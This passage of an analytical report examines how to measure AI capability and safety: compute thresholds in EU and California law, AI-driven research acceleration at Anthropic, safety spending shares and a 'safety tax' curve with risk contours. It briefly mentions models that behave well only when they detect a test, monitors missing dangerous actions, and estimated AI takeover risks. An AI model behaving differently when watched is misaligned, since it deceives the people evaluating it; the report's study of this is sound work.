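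Their reason for leaving out fine-tuning also weakens as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act instead counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

Training compute does not include the compute used to run a model when people use it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that with enough of this compute, a model trained below a legal threshold for training compute could be as powerful as models above it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got both its lowest and highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same training compute.

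A model of GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more compute per answer, because each method of using it eventually stops helping and researchers have to find a better one. But a regulator can't account for the compute used to answer questions just by adding it to the training compute, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. The same model could be below the threshold at one company and above it at another.

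Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to 100 times more training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run at the same performance. A developer that expects more customers may therefore use far more training compute than another developer to reach the same capability.

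### The price of constant quality

Buyers see all these changes in the price of using AI. To measure how fast that price is falling, economists have to hold quality constant, as they do for computers. A laptop that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast is effectively cheaper.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the capability of 782 models from benchmark scores, then calculated how the price of a token changed at a given level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) also attributes the decline to new models, but estimates it at about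 70% a year on a large online marketplace.

Other researchers follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance and find much faster declines:

| What the estimate follows | Price after one year, if it starts at $100 |
|---|---|
| The same model's price per token (Zhu) | $93 |
| Price per token at constant capability, average of models on sale (Zhu) | $60 |
| Quality-adjusted price on one marketplace (Zhang and colleagues) | $30 |
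| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark performance (cited by Zhu) | $10 to $20 |
| Cheapest way to complete a set of tasks (cited by Zhu) | About $8 |
| Cheapest model above various thresholds on single benchmarks (cited by Zhu) | $0.11 to $11 |

The estimates cover different periods and quantities. They all track the cost of running a model, and none directly measures algorithmic progress, because prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition and decisions to train small models for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives one estimate of how fast prices fall for models with openly available weights once the effect of hardware is removed. The fall is about threefold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

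Zhu also shows how much a price index depends on the capability scale behind it. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but it cut the estimated rate of price decline by more than half under two of the three statistical methods Zhu tried. This is because the index depends on the distances between models on the scale as well as their order, and those distances were not robust to removing the benchmarks.

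### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though its provider can try to rebut this. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

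The EU began to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now examine models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) sets out.

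California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenues above $500 million.

Heim and Koessler defend such compute thresholds as a first filter. More compute improves a model's predictions, better predictions usually make it more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these relationships is loose, so Heim and Koessler argue that compute should decide only which models get a closer look, and that capability tests should then determine what protection each model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects using compute to decide whether a developer may go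 ahead with a risky activity.

Hooker considers the existing thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail. No government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also regularly beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% of the parameters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because compute also depends on the amount of training text, and developers often train small models on far more of it. The 41-fold differences that Mertens and colleagues found at equal compute support her point better.

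Some of these errors are acceptable in a filter. Catching a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous one is worse, and the EU's rules for modified models show how that could happen. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Yet many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied used less than 1% of the original training compute and improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

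Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a percentile, so that the law would cover, say, the top 5% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines several measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is no safer once better models push it out of the top 5%.

Lawmakers could also base the threshold on capability itself. That would be closer to what they care about, but a developer can't test a model it has not yet trained, so it would learn which rules applied only after making the riskiest decisions about security. A capability threshold would also have all the problems of benchmarks. For example, an update to Epoch's index could move an unchanged model from just below a legal limit of 150 to just above it. Compute is less relevant to risk than capability is, but a company can know in advance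 whether its model will exceed a compute threshold.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic progress changes what a fixed threshold means. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP needs 10^25 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, two years later. The result is very sensitive to the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Rental cost, if 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million |
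|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $780,000 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | $190,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | $1,900 |

The sixfold rate is plausible for small models too. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in roughly two years, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. That is about sevenfold a year, although part of the drop came from techniques that only some developers had.

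A regulator that wanted to keep covering models as capable as those of 2024 would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold. If the threshold fell sixfold each year, it would come close to 10^23 FLOP within two years, and the rules for the most dangerous models would apply to nearly every general-purpose model.

Growing training budgets push more models over any fixed compute threshold. In 2024, Hooker wrote that no model in use met the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The largest training runs have now probably passed it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. A regulator with limited staff would have reason to raise the threshold.

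Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to guard against a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to reach. If it is meant to guard against abilities that no one has seen before, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

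Lowering the threshold also stops working at some point. Regulators can watch large data centres, but *The Closing Window* warns that training could eventually need so little compute that it could move to small clusters nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, no compute threshold would be enforceable.

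## Can labour and money stand in for capability or safety?

Developers pay for researchers as well as compute, and some safety work consists almost entirely of people's time. Like compute, hours and dollars can stand in for a level of capability or safety only if a given amount of work always achieves about the same result. Economists have found that this usually does not hold for research in general.

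### Research effort and research results

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort as the number of researchers the money could have hired, calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A company that spends $600 million a year when researchers earn $300,000 has an effort of 2,000 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Dividing by the wage also keeps pay rises from counting as extra effort, so if the budget and the wage both double, measured effort stays the same.

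Bloom and colleagues then compared effort with results:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Someone tracking only effort would have thought chip research was speeding up enormously, although its results arrived at a constant rate. Across the whole US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

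A standard model describes this with one number, β:

growth rate of A = effort × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology. If β is 0, each 1% improvement takes the same effort as the last. If β is 1, the effort needed for the next 1% doubles every time the technology doubles. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for chips. Chips improved more than a million-fold, so even this small β greatly increased the effort needed for each further 1%. To infer the level of AI capability from the effort behind it, we need to know β for AI.

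### What one per cent costs

METR (2026) estimated the cost of progress in one narrow area of AI research, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips of a specified type. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who remembered spending an average of 24 hours on each of six contributions. The six contributions together gave a 9.8% speed-up, or about 14 hours of work per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each contribution from its code and the discussion around it. That gave about 10 hours per 1%, which METR multiplied by 1.58 to get about 16, because the model's estimates for the six contributions were too low by that factor. At $150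 an hour, each 1% cost about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The cost of each 1% improvement stayed roughly constant while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, so β was close to 0 over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and earlier in the contest each 1% cost only about $200. METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas and found that the early ones mostly imported or adapted known techniques. Other researchers had already done most of the work, and the cost doesn't include their hours. Among all the contributions, an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

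The estimate therefore depends on which hours METR counted. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours METR counted for an average contribution. The estimate also omits people who tried but never set a record.

METR wanted the figure so that it could compare AI agents with people. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. In runs costing up to $10,000, Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster, which gave it a horizon of $3,300. But its horizon would be $120 if people could actually achieve each 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The Decoder's *METR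 introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5, so its results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### When AI does part of the work

An hour or a salary was a fairly stable unit when people did all the research, but it is much less stable now. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each and spends another $30 million on running AI agents. Bloom and colleagues' method divides the total of $60 million by the $300,000 salary, which gives an effort of 200 researchers. If the agents do as much as 900 people, the true figure is 1,000. If the price of running the agents then halves, measured effort falls to 150 researchers, even though the laboratory is doing the same amount of work.

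Counting human hours has a similar problem, because how much people get done in an hour can depend on which AI model they use. In a pilot trial reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on this task.

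The trial compares two AI models, so it does not give the speed-up over people working alone, which has become hard to measure. In a trial from early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20%. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they no longer trust the data from a second trial. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they are probably the ones who benefit from it most. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

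Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the size of even the lower figures. It also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

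The speed-up from AI can differ from the gain in value because people change what they work on. METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. An engineer might use AI to build a display in one hour instead of ten, but wouldn't have built it if it had taken ten. The speed-up on that task is tenfold, but the gain in value may be tiny.

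The volume of code has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes that coding agents alone have at least doubled what a researcher there gets done, but others at METR disagree.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from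 March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

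The public data also fit another explanation. The training method behind reasoning models may have sped up progress later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that some of it came from progress becoming easier.

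If AI caused the acceleration, the amount of research work at Anthropic rose enormously, but if the cause was a new training method, the amount of work may have changed little while each hour achieved more. The index rises by the same amount in both cases, so we can't infer from it how much effort was involved.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the rise in effort would have to be if AI were the cause. Her argument can be followed with the figures from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which the best models gain 0.55 units a year, 0.3 of them from better methods and 0.25 from more compute:

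1. Doubling the pace means gaining 1.1 units a year. If compute still provides 0.25, better methods must provide 0.85, which is 2.8 times as much as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiment compute does not grow any faster, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. A 2.8-fold increase then takes about eight times the labour.
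3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, but METR's experience with surveys is a reason not to rely on that agreement. The second step matters most. If labour counted for only a third of the result and compute for two-thirds, the same increase would take 22 times the labour, but with the shares reversed it would take less than five times.

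Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not translate easily into labour. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed amount of work and staff had done the rest at their old pace, they would have finished only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold increase in labour would require AI also to greatly speed up the work that people still lead, or to do a great deal of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Since Claude led almost none of the research in February, AI can have contributed to the first months of the acceleration only as an assistant.

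| Figure | What increased | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 | Value of technical workers' output, by their own estimate | Working without AI |
| 1.8 | Speed on one fixed research task with Fable 5 | The same task with Opus 4.6 |
| 1.9 | Yearly gain on Anthropic's internal index | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 8 | Code merged per day at Anthropic | 2021–2024 |
| About 10 | Research labour at Anthropic, as Cotra infers it | Researchers without AI |

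A headline that AI has "doubled" research could refer to several of these rows, which measure different things.

### Thresholds based on the speed of research

Some companies now tie safety commitments to the speed of their own research. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold that the company would reach if effective compute grew as much in one year as it would in two at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put this at about a 1,000-fold increase in a year, instead of the usual 35-fold. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 refers to capability in general. Its threshold is met if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

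The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used both labour and speed to define capability levels. A model reached the "high" level if, compared with 2024, it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the "critical" level was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

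The advantage of this kind of threshold over a capability test is that it responds to AI's actual effect on the pace of development, but nobody can measure that pace precisely enough. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, that estimate cannot be distinguished from 2, yet a commitment depends on the difference.

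Judgements therefore differ on whether Anthropic has crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability.

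### How much work goes into safety

Nobody has an index of safety to set beside Epoch's, so people often use the share of staff, papers or money devoted to it. The published shares are small:

- Staff: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, estimated in 2023 that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine-learning researchers. That is 0.3%.
- Papers: Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of the AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety.
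- Money: 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated that about $50 million went into reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies and others spent billions on making AI more capable.

Much of the gap between 0.3% and 2% probably comes from different definitions of safety. Aschenbrenner counted only work on making advanced AI follow human intentions, while the observatory used a much broader definition.

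Several people have proposed targets for such shares. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If the other two-thirds went to capability, safety spending would be half of capability spending.

OpenAI had made a narrower promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

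The pledge would have covered a smaller share of OpenAI's compute each year even if the company had kept it, because it applied only to the compute secured by mid-2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, promises 20 of them to safety, and then triples its total every year. After three years it has 2,700 units, and the promised 20 are 0.7% of the total.

### Why safety spending is a weak measure of safety

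To calculate any of these shares, someone must decide which work is for safety. Training a model on human preferences began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company with a research budget of $100 million might spend $5 million on studying how models work inside and $15 million on training on human preferences. It could truthfully report a safety share of 5% or 20%. Counting half of the $15 million as safety gives 12.5%, which is just as arbitrary. A better rule would count only the work that the company would drop if it did not care about safety, but outsiders can't observe which work that is, and the company may not know.

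Companies also spend money on work that achieves nothing. Some failed work should be counted, since the NanoGPT contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. Waste from a badly run project should not be. If one company spends $50 million on a monitor that misses most dangerous actions, and another spends $5 million on one that catches nearly all of them, ranking the two by spending puts them in the wrong order. Companies can also use safety methods that others have published, so a low budget does not prove that a company's models are unsafe.

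AI labour can also make spending a misleading measure of safety work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because its results are harder to measure. Suppose a company spends 20% of its budget on safety and the rest on capability, and AI makes its capability researchers four times as productive and its safety researchers twice as productive. The ratio of capability work to safety work goes from 80:20 to 320:40, so safety's share of the work falls from 20% to 11% while its share of the budget stays at 20%. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the speed-up separately for the two kinds of research. They also propose recording headcount, how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided, and what share of research spending goes on capital rather than people.

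Rewarding companies for one kind of spending gives them a reason to relabel other expenses to match. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. Using tax records, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that about 24% of the reported research spending was relabelled expenses. Tax officials can at least check invoices against an official definition of research, but AI safety has no agreed definition. So much of the work serves both capability and safety that a company could meet a one-third safety target largely by reclassifying what it already does.

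Spending shares are still useful in two ways. A company that promises a budget and does not deliver it reveals something about its priorities, whatever the money would have achieved. A very low share is also informative, because a company with thousands of researchers but only three people working on safety is unlikely to find problems that nobody else has found.

### How national accounts dealt with the same problem

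Statisticians have long measured some kinds of output by what they cost to produce. To work out how much an industry produces, they normally take the value of its sales and remove the effect of price changes. State schools and hospitals mostly don't sell their services, so for decades statisticians compiling national accounts assumed that their output equalled their inputs, such as staff, buildings and supplies.

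Productivity is output divided by inputs, so it could never change under a convention that measured output by inputs. A hospital that treated 10% more patients with the same staff and supplies showed no increase in output. If it hired 10% more staff and treated no more patients, its measured output rose. Similarly, if safety is measured by spending, a company that found a way to do equally good safety testing for half the money would appear to have become less safe.

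Britain began to replace the convention in 1998 by counting activities, such as pupils taught and operations performed. But under this method, a fire brigade that prevents fires seems to produce less, because it attends fewer of them. In 2003 the government's chief statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson to work out a better method. The Atkinson Review, published in 2005, recommended counting the services delivered, weighting them, and adjusting for quality. It said the adjustment should cover only the part of an outcome that the service caused, since exam results also depend on pupils' parents, and health also depends on how patients live. Atkinson also wanted statisticians to check productivity figures against independent evidence.

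Much of this also applies to AI safety. Evaluators can measure what safety work achieves, such as how many hours of expert attack a model withstands or how much less often it cheats. They should credit the safety team only with the improvement due to its work, not with any that comes from greater capability. If they recorded spending separately, they could see whether a million dollars buys more protection than it did a year earlier.

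The method works less well for services that protect everyone at once. Nobody can count the wars an army has deterred, and British statisticians kept valuing defence at cost long after they had stopped doing so for schools. Preventing an AI catastrophe is more like defence than teaching, so spending may remain the only figure available for that part of safety, even though it measures a company's effort rather than how safe its models are.

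## How is a safety tax curve built?

Cotton-Barratt builds a safety tax curve from the amount of safety work that a technology requires at each level of capability. This amount doesn't depend on what a company actually spends on safety, which is a poor guide to how safe its systems are. The curve shows when safety work has to be largest compared with capability work. Nobody has measured such a curve for AI, and Cotton-Barratt's own graphs are sketches.

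### Required safety at each level of capability

Let C be the capability level of a dangerous technology and S the safety level that would avert the danger. A graph of S against C can take two simple shapes. If the problem has a lasting solution, S rises until someone finds it and then stays flat. Error-correcting codes, for example, are a lasting solution to noise corrupting messages. If the problem changes as the technology advances, S keeps rising. In computer security, for example, each advance in software and networks gives attackers new ways to attack.

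Most real problems combine the two. Error-correcting codes make every message slightly longer, while programmers can close many individual security holes for good. People also describe AI safety in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. Some speak of solving the alignment problem, after which the work would stop, and others of paying a safety tax indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted a single picture that could cover both, and a curve that rises steeply and then almost levels off has features of each.

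To give C and S a common unit, Cotton-Barratt measures each by the work one would expect it to take. Both are running totals, not yearly budgets. Suppose a technology has these requirements:

| Capability work so far | Safety work required so far | Average tax | Marginal tax since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.01 billion | 1% | |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% | 22% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% | 53% |
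| $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% | 6% |

The average safety tax covers all the work so far, and the marginal tax covers only the latest step. When capability work grows by $90 billion, from $10 billion to $100 billion, safety work grows by $48 billion, so the marginal tax is 48 ÷ 90, or 53%. The average tax rises when the marginal tax is above it and falls when it is below.

Confusing the two can be dangerous. At the end of this example, the average tax is 10%, and a regulator might conclude that developers should always spend 10% as much on safety as on capability. A developer that followed this rule would have spent $10 billion on safety when it reached the $100 billion level, which requires $50 billion. To be high enough throughout, a fixed rate would have to match the peak of 50%. The developer would then have spent $500 billion on safety by the end, when only $100 billion was needed.

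### Choosing the axes

On ordinary axes, the first $10 billion of capability work would take up only 1% of the graph's width. Cotton-Barratt therefore uses logarithmic axes, on which every tenfold increase covers the same distance. A constant tax is a straight line at 45 degrees, because ten times the capability work always requires ten times the safety work. The tax rises where the curve is steeper than 45 degrees and falls where it is shallower. In the example, capability work grows tenfold at each step, while safety work grows 200-fold, then 25-fold, then twofold.

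The last change is to put the tax on the vertical axis, so that lines of constant tax are horizontal. The curve in the example then runs from 1% up to 20% and 50%, and back down to 10%. Equal steps on the capability axis may not be equal steps in capability, a problem that affects Epoch's index and the time horizon. Stretching or squeezing the axis to correct this would change how sudden the peak looks, but not its height.

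### Peak, suddenness, duration and long-run level

Cotton-Barratt lists four features that determine how hard it would be for developers and governments to keep up with the requirement, and guesses that they matter in this order:

- The height of the peak. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, whereas one of 1,000 times capability spending would take extraordinary cooperation.
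- How suddenly the tax rises.
- How long it stays high. People may accept a large sacrifice more readily if it is temporary.
- The level at which it settles, since competition has more time to wear down safety spending in the long run.

A sudden rise is especially awkward if capability comes in large jumps. Suppose a developer has reached the $10 billion level with the required $2 billion of safety work. It then does another $90 billion of capability work while keeping its average tax at 20%. It has now done $20 billion of safety work but needs $50 billion, so it would have to do another $30 billion before going further, while its competitors might carry on.

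Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak for most dangerous technologies. A weak technology requires little safety work. Once a technology is mature, researchers have nothing important left to discover about making it more capable or safer, so the tax covers only what it takes to use it safely. In between, developers also need to complete the remaining safety research. There may be several peaks, for instance if developers switch to a new kind of system. The tax may also never rise above its long-run level, most likely if researchers finish the safety research before they finish making the technology efficient.

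### Risk contours

More safety work usually lowers a risk without removing it, which a single curve dividing safe systems from unsafe ones can't show. Cotton-Barratt therefore draws several curves, called risk contours, each joining points with the same level of risk. A government that will accept a risk of 1% can follow the 1% contour to see what safety tax is needed at each capability level. If developers will accept a safety tax of at most 20%, the government can follow the flat line at 20% to see which contours it crosses.

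The contours lie close together when engineers understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means having backups. They lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is. An earlier essay by Cotton-Barratt, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, offers a simple way to estimate the distance. It assumes that a problem needs some fixed but unknown amount of work, and that every doubling within a plausible range is equally likely to contain that amount. Then

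chance that the work is enough = log(work done ÷ lowest plausible amount) ÷ log(highest plausible amount ÷ lowest plausible amount)

Suppose engineers are fairly sure that the $100 billion capability level requires between $40 billion and $60 billion of safety work. For a less familiar technology at the same level, the range might be $5 billion to $500 billion:

| Accepted chance that the safety work is not enough | Work required, familiar technology | Work required, unfamiliar technology |
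|---|---|---|
| 50% | $49 billion | $50 billion |
| 25% | $54 billion | $158 billion |
| 10% | $58 billion | $315 billion |

The two technologies have almost the same middle estimates, but reducing the risk to 10% takes a safety tax of 58% for one and 315% for the other. The formula also assumes that the problem can be solved. If there were a 20% chance that no amount of work would solve it, there would be no risk contour below 20% at that capability level.

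Experience can bring the contours closer together. If a developer of the unfamiliar technology spent $50 billion and could see that the problem remained, it could rule out the lower half of the range. The chance that the next $50 billion would solve the problem would rise from 15% to 30%. But the developer needs a way to tell whether the problem is solved, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could make an unsolved problem look solved.

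*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates for AI that work somewhat like contours, with effort measured partly in time. Its five plans range from strong international cooperation, with ten years for safety work, to almost no dedicated effort. Charbel Raphael lists the corresponding risks of an AI takeover as 7%, 13%, 20%, 45% and 75%. These are judgements rather than measurements, but by these estimates, the contours for AI are very far apart.

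Contours show what each level of risk costs, but choosing a level also requires knowing what safety is worth. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economic analysis, finds that in most of the scenarios it considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk could be justified even if people gave no weight to future generations. The safety tax this implies depends on how much companies spend on AI capability. In an economy of $30 trillion, 1% is $300 billion, which is a tax of 50% if companies spend $600 billion on capability and 300% if they spend $100 billion.

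### Placing a real system on the curve

A developer can't find its position on the curve by adding up what it has spent, because the axes show expected work, not actual work. Suppose a company has spent $100 billion on capability and $50 billion on safety, as the curve requires. Its safety team may have chosen a poor method and achieved only what others would achieve with $10 billion. Or its capability team may have been lucky and built a system that would normally cost $300 billion. In either case, the company could be in danger even though its spending matches the curve.

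To find out, the company has to test the system and then work out how much effort its results would normally take. It can do this roughly for capability, because Ho and colleagues have estimated how benchmark scores rise with training compute. Nobody has a similar estimate for safety that would show, say, how many dollars it normally takes to make a system resist expert attack for seven hours.

The requirement is also unknown in advance. Researchers can estimate the part of the curve that developers have already passed, but planning depends mostly on the peak, which researchers have to guess at if developers haven't reached it yet.

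Another difficulty is that the totals mix research with running costs. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion building identical models and $3 billion on safety research, and a monitoring system adds 10% to the cost of running each model. One company spends $10 billion running its model, so its tax is $4 billion on $20 billion, or 20%. The other has more customers and spends $90 billion, so its tax is $12 billion on $100 billion, or 12%. The companies appear at different points on both axes even though their models are equally capable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges the problem but expects research and running costs to be linked closely enough for practical purposes.

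Jan Leike, formerly one of OpenAI's safety leaders, separates three kinds of safety tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The development tax is the work of making a model safer. The performance tax is how much worse the safer model performs, which can be expressed as the extra computing it needs to match the less safe one. If it always has to produce two answers and choose the better one, the tax is 100%. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. A company facing strong competition might lose many customers over a 10% performance tax, because it raises the cost of every answer. The same company might easily afford a much larger sum for research that it pays for only once.

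The order of the work matters too. Some safety research can begin only when sufficiently capable systems exist to study, and some takes years however much money it gets. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for working early, other things being equal, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* instead describes a plan in which a leading company would use most of its lead over competitors for safety work once AI could automate research, because AI would then speed up that work more. Each view could be right about a different kind of work, but the curve gives the same weight to a billion dollars of either kind.

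Safety also covers separate problems, so a company that spends $50 billion on stopping criminals from misusing its models may have done almost nothing about models that pursue aims of their own. Earlier work can lose its value if developers move to a new kind of system, and the running total then overstates the company's protection.

### Where the peak may lie for AI

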